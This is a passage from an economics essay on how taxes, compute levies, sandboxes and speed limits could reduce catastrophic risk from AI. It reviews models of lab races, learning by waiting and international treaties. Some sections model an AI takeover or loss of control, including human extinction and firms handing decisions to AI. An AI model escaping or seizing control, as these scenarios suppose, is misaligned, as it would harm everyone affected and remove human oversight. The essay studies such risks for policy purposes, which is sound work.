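The best budget for safety research can be smaller than in the main case whether the research is more effective or less effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, society can reach a low risk with less money and has little reason to spend more. If it would remove only 20%, each dollar reduces risk too little to justify spending as much as in the main case. With the other numbers unchanged, the best budget falls to zero when a year's GDP would remove less than about 15%.

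Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small and hard to reduce. A government could therefore accept Jones's model and still spend nothing if it believed safety research was nearly useless.

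For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, mainly by limiting their own activity, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that the analogy is limited and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Neither this comparison nor his main case depends on counting the welfare of future generations. People alive today would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, and they have enough to lose to justify the spending.

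### Waiting to find out

In Jones's model, the planner knows the probability of catastrophe. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a planner who does not know whether a new technology is dangerous but can find out by waiting.

Every sector of the model economy starts with an old technology, which improves by 2% a year, and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive at a random time, after 20 years on average. From then on, every sector using the technology would suffer damage worth between one and five times its output, and the damage would grow as the technology improved. The planner would then want every sector to go back to the old technology, but half of those that had switched couldn't.

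Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. In this model, the number of sectors that have adopted the technology affects neither how fast society learns nor the odds of a disaster. Early adoption only increases the number of sectors that may be stuck with the damage, so the best adoption path is gradual and starts with the sectors where the technology could do least harm. The table shows this path, calculated from the paper's formula and numbers.

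| Years | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Sectors using the technology if it improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | All | All |

The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly after the first two decades, although it's more useful. One reason is that a sector that can't switch away from it suffers damage that grows faster. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at one unit a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or 71 units, if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 units if it grows by 3.8%. The other reason is that delay sacrifices relatively little of the benefit. When output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the total benefit comes in the distant future, and a planner who waits a few more years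 still gets that part.

Faster improvement speeds up adoption in the early years, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. It also speeds up adoption throughout if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Faster improvement can therefore slow adoption only if a disaster would be severe enough that society would rather abandon the technology.

### Why a single tax rate fails

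Firms adopt too early in this economy because each one would bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman derive a tax for each sector that would correct this:

tax = (yearly chance of disaster) × (chance of being stuck) × (discounted damage the firm would not bear).

Suppose that a disaster in a sector would cause damage equal to four times the sector's output, and that the sector's firms would bear half of the damage. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the tax starts at 71% of the sector's output and falls to about 19% after 30 years without a disaster.

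This is the worse-aftermath term in the general tax formula. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that using the technology does not make a disaster more likely, so the added-risk term, which makes up all of Tsur and Zemel's doomsday tax, is zero. This helps explain why the two taxes move in opposite directions. In Tsur and Zemel's growing economy, the hazard tax rises forever because people become richer. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax eventually fades away if society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves.

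A single tax rate for every sector generally can't do the same job. Suppose AI on social media would do damage worth four times its output, with the companies bearing a quarter of it, and AI in accounting would do damage worth twice its output, with the accountants bearing all of it. The planner wants accountants to adopt first. But social media companies would bear less damage relative to output, so they adopt first, and a uniform tax delays both without changing the order. A uniform tax works only if the sectors where AI would do the most harm to society are also the ones where it would do the most harm to firms.

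Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox for such cases. Low-damage sectors may use the technology freely, while the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox always improves on no regulation, and they find that combining a sandbox with a uniform tax works better than either alone.

A regulator may also know less than the developers do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposes a fixed tax together with a hard limit that tightens or loosens as the regulator's beliefs change. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns both by waiting and by developing the technology further, but it can't undo what it has developed. An adaptive limit on the speed of development then works well however the firm learns and whatever its preferences. The case for a limit resembles the case for capping pollution at its previous high when the threshold for catastrophe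 is unknown.

### When there is no second try

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a society that has no chance to learn from a disaster. They consider AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do. Output could then grow as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. They compare a future in which the AI's goals match human welfare with several in which they do not. In some of these, people die out as soon as the AI takes over. In others, they die out later, when a risk that had been building up unnoticed is realised or when the AI gains a new capability.

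They expect a takeover to be irreversible, so developers have to get the AI's goals right on the first critical attempt. They also give an economic reason to expect a takeover. A firm that hands its decisions to AI cuts its costs, and competition pushes its rivals to do the same, so society could give up control even though each firm was only trying to keep up. The externality has the same form as the one in Tsur and Zemel's energy market.

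Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and may prefer not to develop the AI at all if the risk can't be reduced to zero. Like Jones's cut-offs, the choice not to develop AI depends on the assumption that welfare has an upper limit. Without that limit, the prospect of immense wealth can outweigh the chance of extinction, although the planner would still pay a great deal for safety.

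These models imply that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. That argument depends on both willingness to pay and how much risk research can remove. The planner in Jones's spending model would give up more than half a year's GDP to remove the avoidable risk, but should spend nothing if no available research removes enough of it.

### Hazards that grow with capability

The economist Li Gan has written the models closest to the pollution literature, and he cites Cropper, Tsur and Zemel, and Polasky and colleagues as forerunners. His *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* follows an AI developer that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The monthly hazard of losing control is

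[h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] × exp(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model, Ḟ is the speed at which it improves, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The function h gives the state hazard and k the step hazard. The hazard thus depends on a stock, as in the pollution models, but society can build up a second stock that reduces it.

Gan's regulator commits to two limits instead of using a tax. The monthly hazard must stay below a ceiling, and no advance may arrive more than twelve months late, since a rival might otherwise take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model in his scenario would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge, S, has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. A developer that put all its computing power into safety research could add at most 0.236 a month and would need 17.2 months. Development may take at most 30 months, so if safety research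 is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet both limits.

A workable plan needs slightly more productive safety research, because the developer also has to build the stronger models. Gan studies a plan to do safety research first and then develop AI at the original pace. The delay is less of a drawback than it seems, because computing power grows fourfold in a year. After waiting a year, the developer needs an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to develop AI at the original pace, and it can use the rest for safety. If safety research is 69% as productive as he assumes, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

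These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements, which Gan avoids calling estimates. A year's delay adds little danger because Gan chose to make the first model in the scenario fairly safe, with a hazard of about 0.2% a month.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a developer should take computing power for extra safety research from serving customers or from research on stronger models. Slowing research on stronger models gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays the date when customers get a better model and the computing power that research no longer needs. If customers would receive more than about 64% of all computing power at that date, the developer should take the computing power for safety only from customers. Otherwise, it should take some from research as well. In the main case, taking computing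 power only from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

In Gan's model, the developer should do proportionally more of this safety work early on, because early knowledge protects every later model. In Jones's 2016 growth model and Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, by contrast, society shifts resources towards safety as it grows richer, if η is high enough. Gan attributes the difference partly to his assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does, so knowledge gained late is useful only briefly.

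Gan's regulator sets no tax, but *Cognitive Debt* derives one. The tax covers the added crisis risk, the loss of shared human skills, and the higher standard that each user sets for everyone else. All three costs are larger after a long calm period, because the economy has become more fragile during it. After a year without a disaster, the optimal tax therefore rises in this model, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's it falls relative to output. A regulator setting a tax after a quiet decade would need to know whether the calm was evidence of safety or whether the danger had been growing.

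### Comparison with the climate models

People who pay for climate policy today mostly protect people who will live later. A planner in the AI models expects the danger within years or decades, so the people who give something up are often the ones who gain. The case for spending therefore depends less on altruism, but that doesn't settle how to share the burden. Tsur and Zemel's hazard tax falls on the owners of cheap dirty energy. In the AI models, the burden falls on consumers who lose growth, firms that have to wait, or customers who get less service. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on AI could also redistribute gains and losses and fund regulators.

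A stock of pollution can decay and bring society back from a dangerous level, but none of the main AI models has a similar process for capability. Each deals with this problem by assumption. Jones assumes the danger ends when society stops advancing. Gan assumes it ends when the most capable AI arrives, for example because that AI, if people still control it, can help them control its successors. If AI at the level already reached still posed a 1% risk of extinction each year after Jones's society stopped advancing, the chance of extinction over the next century would be 63%.

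The planners also learn differently. Lemoine and Traeger's planner learns that a temperature is safe by reaching it, while Acemoglu and Lensman's learns from the passing of time, even though the technology keeps improving. The second assumption may overstate how much we can learn about AI's safety, because ten years without a catastrophe from weak systems are poor evidence about a much stronger one. Growiec and Prettner also expect that the first system that matters will leave no room for a second attempt.

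The discount rate matters less for Jones's single gamble than for a hazard tax. Raising it from 0.5% to 3% cut the tax in Tsur and Zemel's example by a factor of 19. The same change in the discount rate on total welfare raises Jones's cut-off at η = 2 from about 2.2% to 5.5%, a factor of 2.5. The cut-off changes less because discounting reduces both the future losses from extinction and the future gains from faster growth.

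That changes if AI lengthens lives. In the case where consumption becomes infinite and η is 2, Jones lowers the discount rate on total welfare from 2% to 0.55%. This reduces the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% without medical gains, because the future at stake is worth more, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves mortality. With halved mortality, the discount rate on total welfare in the world with AI is only 0.05%. That world is then worth about 11 times as much as the one without AI, so a planner who adds up welfare would accept a very high risk to reach it. The climate models have no such result because burning fuel never lengthens lives in them.

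## Would a tax on compute or capability reproduce the model's tax?

Tsur and Zemel's tax corrects the market exactly in their model, but the model makes the regulator's job easy. The regulator knows how much each unit of emissions adds to the hazard and can measure each firm's emissions. The polluters are many and small, so none can change the hazard alone or gain by polluting faster than the others. One regulator has authority over them all, and clean energy at a constant price replaces whatever the tax drives out. AI meets none of these conditions fully, and some of the gaps matter much more than others.

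### What to tax

Capability has no agreed unit, so a tax on it needs a stand-in, most obviously compute, the chips and electricity that train and run AI models. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, that monitoring the chips could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

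But compute is an input, like fuel, and its risk is much less predictable than the carbon dioxide from a tonne of coal. In Gan's reference case, a lab uses 50% of its compute to develop stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A flat tax on compute would tax safety research at the same rate as the development of stronger models, which makes that research necessary. Exempting safety research would help only if the regulator could recognise it, and Gan notes that this is hard, partly because genuine safety research can also make models more capable. A lab can also switch its chips between uses, and Gan quotes the AI company Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

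The right tax base also depends on which hazard dominates. A step hazard calls for a tax on training models, and a state hazard calls for a tax on running them. Brian Slesinsky proposed a small tax on each request that a program sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving AI to run unsupervised in a loop. The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, objects that developers would respond by training the most powerful model they could, so that each request would be worth the tax. He prefers a tax on training runs, at a rate that rises with their size.

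Either tax would need constant revision. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. With a fixed tax per unit of compute, the tax paid for that capability would also halve each year, falling to about 3% of the original amount after five years. Better safeguards would be a reason to lower the rate of either tax. A tax on only released models would also miss the strongest ones, since AI companies often have more capable systems in-house than they have made public.

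### A careful firm and a careless one

Suppose two firms use compute, and the next unit is worth 10 − x/10 to a firm that already uses x units. The safer firm has good safeguards, so each unit it uses causes an expected harm of 1 by raising the chance of a catastrophe. Each unit the riskier firm uses causes an expected harm of 5. The best flat tax is 3, the average of the two harms.

| | Safer firm's compute | Riskier firm's compute | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
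|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 100 | 600 | 400 |
| Flat tax of 3 | 70 | 70 | 420 | 490 |
| Taxes of 1 and 5 | 90 | 50 | 340 | 530 |

The flat tax charges the safer firm three times the harm it causes and the riskier firm three fifths of the harm it causes. The flat tax and the matched taxes both lead the firms to use 140 units of compute in total, but the flat tax leaves too much of it with the riskier firm. It still achieves about 70% of the gain from the matched taxes, so a crude tax can be better than none.

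A bigger drawback is that the flat tax gives neither firm a reason to become safer. If the riskier firm faced a tax matched to its risk, it would pay up to 280 for the other firm's safeguards, the same amount society would gain from them. Under the flat tax it would pay nothing for them, because they wouldn't lower its tax bill. Acemoglu and Lensman's uniform tax has a similar weakness, because it treats sectors alike even when their dangers differ.

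Matching a tax rate to each polluter would be impractical with millions of small polluters, but few firms develop the most advanced AI. Lester, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that fewer than five have a realistic chance of winning a race to build human-level AI, and considers a Pigouvian tax better suited to billions of independent actors. But having so few firms makes it easier for a regulator to assess each one, and it could then set each firm's rate according to its safeguards. The regulator would need outside assessors with access to unreleased models.

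### Dearer compute and safety

A tax on compute raises its price, and labs in a race may respond by cutting safety research as well as development. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this response. Each lab in their model buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute devoted to each purpose, and the other letters are constants. In the main version, s is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A lab's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. If any lab causes a disaster, the winner loses the prize and everyone bears a cost.

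They find that for identical labs, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ > α/β. Suppose the increase leads a lab to halve the compute it uses for both safety and performance. That multiplies s by 2^(θβ − α). If α and β both equal one half and the chance of avoiding a disaster was 90% before the price rise, the chance rises to 92.7% at θ = 2, stays the same at θ = 1, and falls to 88.3% at θ = 0.5. The tax therefore reduces risk when the performance gained from extra compute harms safety more than the extra safety compute helps it, and increases risk when it harms safety less.

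Jensen and colleagues suspect a significant trade-off between safety and performance, but that doesn't show that θ exceeds α/β. They also solved the model numerically for many parameter combinations, and they describe the results as robust observations rather than mathematical proofs.

They also let the price differ between labs. A large enough subsidy to one lab makes the risk of disaster as small as desired, because the other labs can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy to a lab that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival often reduces overall safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up.

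Jensen and colleagues' result is a warning against giving a lab a lower rate because of its reputation, without checking what it and its rivals do. It also seems to count against charging the safer firm less, as in the example with two firms. But Jensen and colleagues change only the price of compute, whereas in the example the riskier firm's tax rises if it cuts corners.

### When the polluters are racing

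A large AI company, unlike a small polluter, can change the hazard noticeably and would lose its own business in a catastrophe, so the regulator should charge it only for the loss it ignores. This lowers the tax very little if the catastrophe would kill everyone. At the values used earlier, the future is worth about $17,000 trillion, so a company worth $1 trillion would bear less than a ten-thousandth of the loss.

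The race itself matters more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that choose how much of their compute to put into developing stronger models. A catastrophe started by any one would ruin all three, so each lab counts only a third of the loss its research could cause the industry. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it. The table shows what happens when one or both of these distortions are removed. The duration for labs that count the industry's whole loss comes from the model's formula.

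| What the labs consider | Compute for stronger models | Duration of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the industry's loss, and the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The industry's whole loss, and the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A third of the industry's loss, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule that maximises the labs' joint profits | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

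A tax that covered only the damage labs do to one another would lower the chance of catastrophe to 33%. The labs would still develop faster than under a common rule, because each would be trying to take the prize from the others. But a hazard tax also covers the damage to everyone outside the industry. The model's conditions for the labs' choices imply that if outsiders stood to lose ten times as much as the three labs combined, the tax would slow the labs to about the pace of the common rule. In a doomsday event, outsiders would lose thousands of times as much as the labs.

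A hazard tax could therefore still work in principle despite the race, but it would be hard to collect. In the earlier illustration, the tax on an advance with a one-time, one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe was $1.7 trillion, more than most companies could pay. Once the tax exceeds what a company owns, raising the rate does not change the company's incentives, and the tax works like a ban on the advance.

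*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why a race might continue even if every firm understands the danger. Suppose leading is worth 10 to a firm and following is worth 2, and some firm will deploy in any case, with an expected loss of 15 to everyone. Leading then yields −5 and following yields −13, so the firm races. If the expected loss were 50, the payoffs would be −40 and −48, and the firm would still race. The shared loss doesn't affect the choice because it lowers both payoffs equally. A tax that only the leader pays would reduce the payoff to leading alone, so in this example any tax above 8 would stop the race.

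*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that the risk of disaster can lead firms to hold back even without a tax. In the model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard grows with the distance, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, the only equilibrium is racing. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the firms hold back for safety. In between, either can happen.

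Restraint works in this model because a leading firm that pauses lets safety catch up, and its rival stops too once the firms are level. In the race to deploy, somebody else would take the risk anyway. But the firms care only about profits, so they tolerate a lot of danger. If racing together raises each firm's profits by 20% a year, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can, the two would do better by keeping pace with safety only if the hazard of racing exceeded 10% a year. A society that also counted its own losses would want them to slow down at a much lower hazard. A tax that took half of the profit growth from racing would lower the firms' threshold from 10% to 5%.

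Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see new capabilities only after a delay, a firm that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before they respond. The same delay would let a firm avoid a capability tax for a while.

### Several countries

A tax in one country reaches only the labs there. Development may then move abroad, or foreign labs may expand, so an equally dangerous untaxed model may replace the taxed one. Suppose 60% of the development that a tax prevents at home reappears abroad. If foreign labs are equally risky, global hazard falls by only 40% of the reduction at home. If they are twice as risky, global hazard rises.

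The three-lab model gives some idea of how much the other labs would respond. If one lab cuts its research to the common-rule level and its rivals are free to choose, the rivals cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule covering all three labs.

Climate policy has the same problem, because each country would like the others to bear the cost of cutting emissions. Models of environmental treaties usually predict that only a few countries will join. *International Environmental Agreements under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2015) adds a possible regime shift in damages to a two-period model. It finds that if the probability of the shift rises with pollution in the first period, participation may increase and all countries may cooperate, whereas full cooperation doesn't happen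 if the probability is fixed. If the shift is large enough, the model no longer predicts small coalitions.

The likely reason is that a country that leaves makes its own future riskier. Suppose leaving would save a country 3 units of abatement costs but raise the chance of a shift by five percentage points. If the shift would cost the country 40 units, the added risk is an expected loss of 2, so it leaves. If the shift would cost 80, the expected loss is 4, so it stays. With a fixed probability, the country doesn't have this reason to stay, because leaving doesn't change its risk.

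The same could hold for an AI treaty if a country that left noticeably raised its own risk, which is plausible because only a few countries can build the most advanced systems. But countries developing AI, unlike polluters, may be competing for a prize that only the first can win. A country that believed its rivals would develop dangerous AI anyway would face the same choice as the firm that chooses between −5 and −13.

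There is some movement towards coordination. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. The heads of other American AI companies supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for it. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

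The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that it would not change the race in the three-lab model. The audits could still help a future tax authority because they examine differences between firms that a flat compute tax ignores, but the accord does not require the companies to publish the results.

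### From a total chance to a marginal one

Even a regulator with worldwide authority would have to estimate how much danger each advance adds. Most published estimates give the total chance of a catastrophe, and they differ widely. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of human extinction or something similar was 5%, and 10% on one wording of the question, according to the group's *FAQ*. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, while the AI Futures Project's estimate was 75% for development at full speed.

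These figures cover different events and periods, and the 75% assumes a rapid takeoff with little restraint. Critics also question whether such surveys deserve much weight. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. AI Impacts responds to doubts about its questions by noting that it asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways and got similar answers.

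The spread would be a problem even if the marginal hazard were proportional to the total. A 5% chance corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 0.05 and a 75% chance to 1.39, so the tax would differ by a factor of 27. The spread also makes the objection by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles matter in practice, since developers who disagree this much will respond very differently to the same tax.

However, the marginal hazard isn't proportional to the total. Solving the three-lab model shows how much one more month of delay would lower the accumulated hazard, which is close to what a tax on speed should charge for. The table gives this reduction for labs that put half of their compute into stronger models.

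| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Duration of takeoff at full speed | Fall in accumulated hazard from one month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 months | 0.046 |
| 75% | 18 months | 0.083 |
| 75% | 36 months | 0.104 |
| 25% | 18 months | 0.017 |

Three experts could agree that the total chance of catastrophe is 75% and still justify charges that differ by more than a factor of two. When the total chance falls by two thirds, from 75% to 25%, the value of a month's delay falls by four fifths. That value can also be negative. If safety research taught nothing, a month's delay would only prolong the state hazard and so raise the total chance of catastrophe.

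Surveys would be more useful to a regulator if they asked how the chance would change under a particular policy. The AI Futures Project has done something like this, estimating that the chance would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. That is an informed guess about a package of changes, so a regulator can't use it to work out what to charge for one more training run.

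### Taxes that people have proposed

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) calculates a fee from the added risk of catastrophe, as the hazard tax does. It proposes an intermediary through which competing labs would pool data and computing power. Pooling speeds up progress, so the labs would pay a fee that exactly covers the extra risk. They would pay willingly because a direct deal would be expensive to negotiate and verify, and because a lab that went around the intermediary would lose access to later deals. But the fee applies only to cooperation, so a lab that makes the same advance alone pays nothing.

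Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama, work with the existing tax code. The draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel 2025), proposed corrective taxes on unsafe development, with surcharges and the loss of tax benefits for companies whose AI endangers the public. In the published article, *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety. They argue that regulation appears to handicap only American firms, while a credit can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

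The three-lab model suggests that rewarding safety research is worthwhile but has a limited effect. If every lab had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the labs would also raise their spending on stronger models from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety research would lower it to about 4%. A tax credit for safety research also gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research. Arbel would have the tax authorities demand detailed records and draw on their experience with existing research credits.

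Raising revenue is an easier aim. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* suggests that an AI tax could pay for safety research, and Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should do so. Setting such a tax requires knowing how much money to raise, but not how much danger each chip adds. The tax could be small enough that nobody would move their computing abroad to avoid it.

Most of the American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe have this kind of aim. Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States. None of these measures bases its rate on the chance of a catastrophe,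 but a later hazard tax could use the systems set up to administer them. An electricity tax is already a rough tax on compute, although the tax per unit of compute would fall as chips became more efficient.

Faivre and Cen also point out that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while other bills often need a larger one. They present taxes as a complement to other regulation, and warn that companies may move to avoid them or shape the rules in their own favor.

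### If the danger arrives all at once

The blogger thezvi's main objection is that a tax would act too slowly. If people fear that AI will improve very quickly or escape control, he writes, "a tax won't help", because an AI beyond human control will not pay taxes and tax authorities could not react in time to stop it. Companies can also run models on their own computers, where nobody measures the use, and some countries may refuse to collect the tax.

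One reply is that firms pay a hazard tax before any damage occurs, and a regulator could likewise require them to pay a tax on a training run before starting it. thezvi partly agrees, since he thinks a tax on training would be far easier to enforce than one on use, and that a tax on chips would also help track them. A reader of his post prefers liability law, but a company pays damages only after the harm, and a catastrophe may leave nobody to pay or to sue.

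Collecting the tax early doesn't help if nobody can tell which training run will produce the jump. If one run in a thousand were disastrous and they all looked the same, the regulator would have to charge each developer for a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, about $17 trillion per run at the earlier values. No developer could pay that, so the tax would stop every run. If the regulator instead guessed that the chance was negligible, the tax would stop none. A limit on the size of training runs would have the same information problem, but its effect wouldn't depend on what a company can afford.

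The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy organisation, proposes something between a tax and a ban. Regulators would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff to serving customers or to safety. In the model's terms, the tax would be zero below the threshold and positive above it. This tax would be right only if the marginal hazard is negligible below the threshold and companies notice when they are about to cross it.
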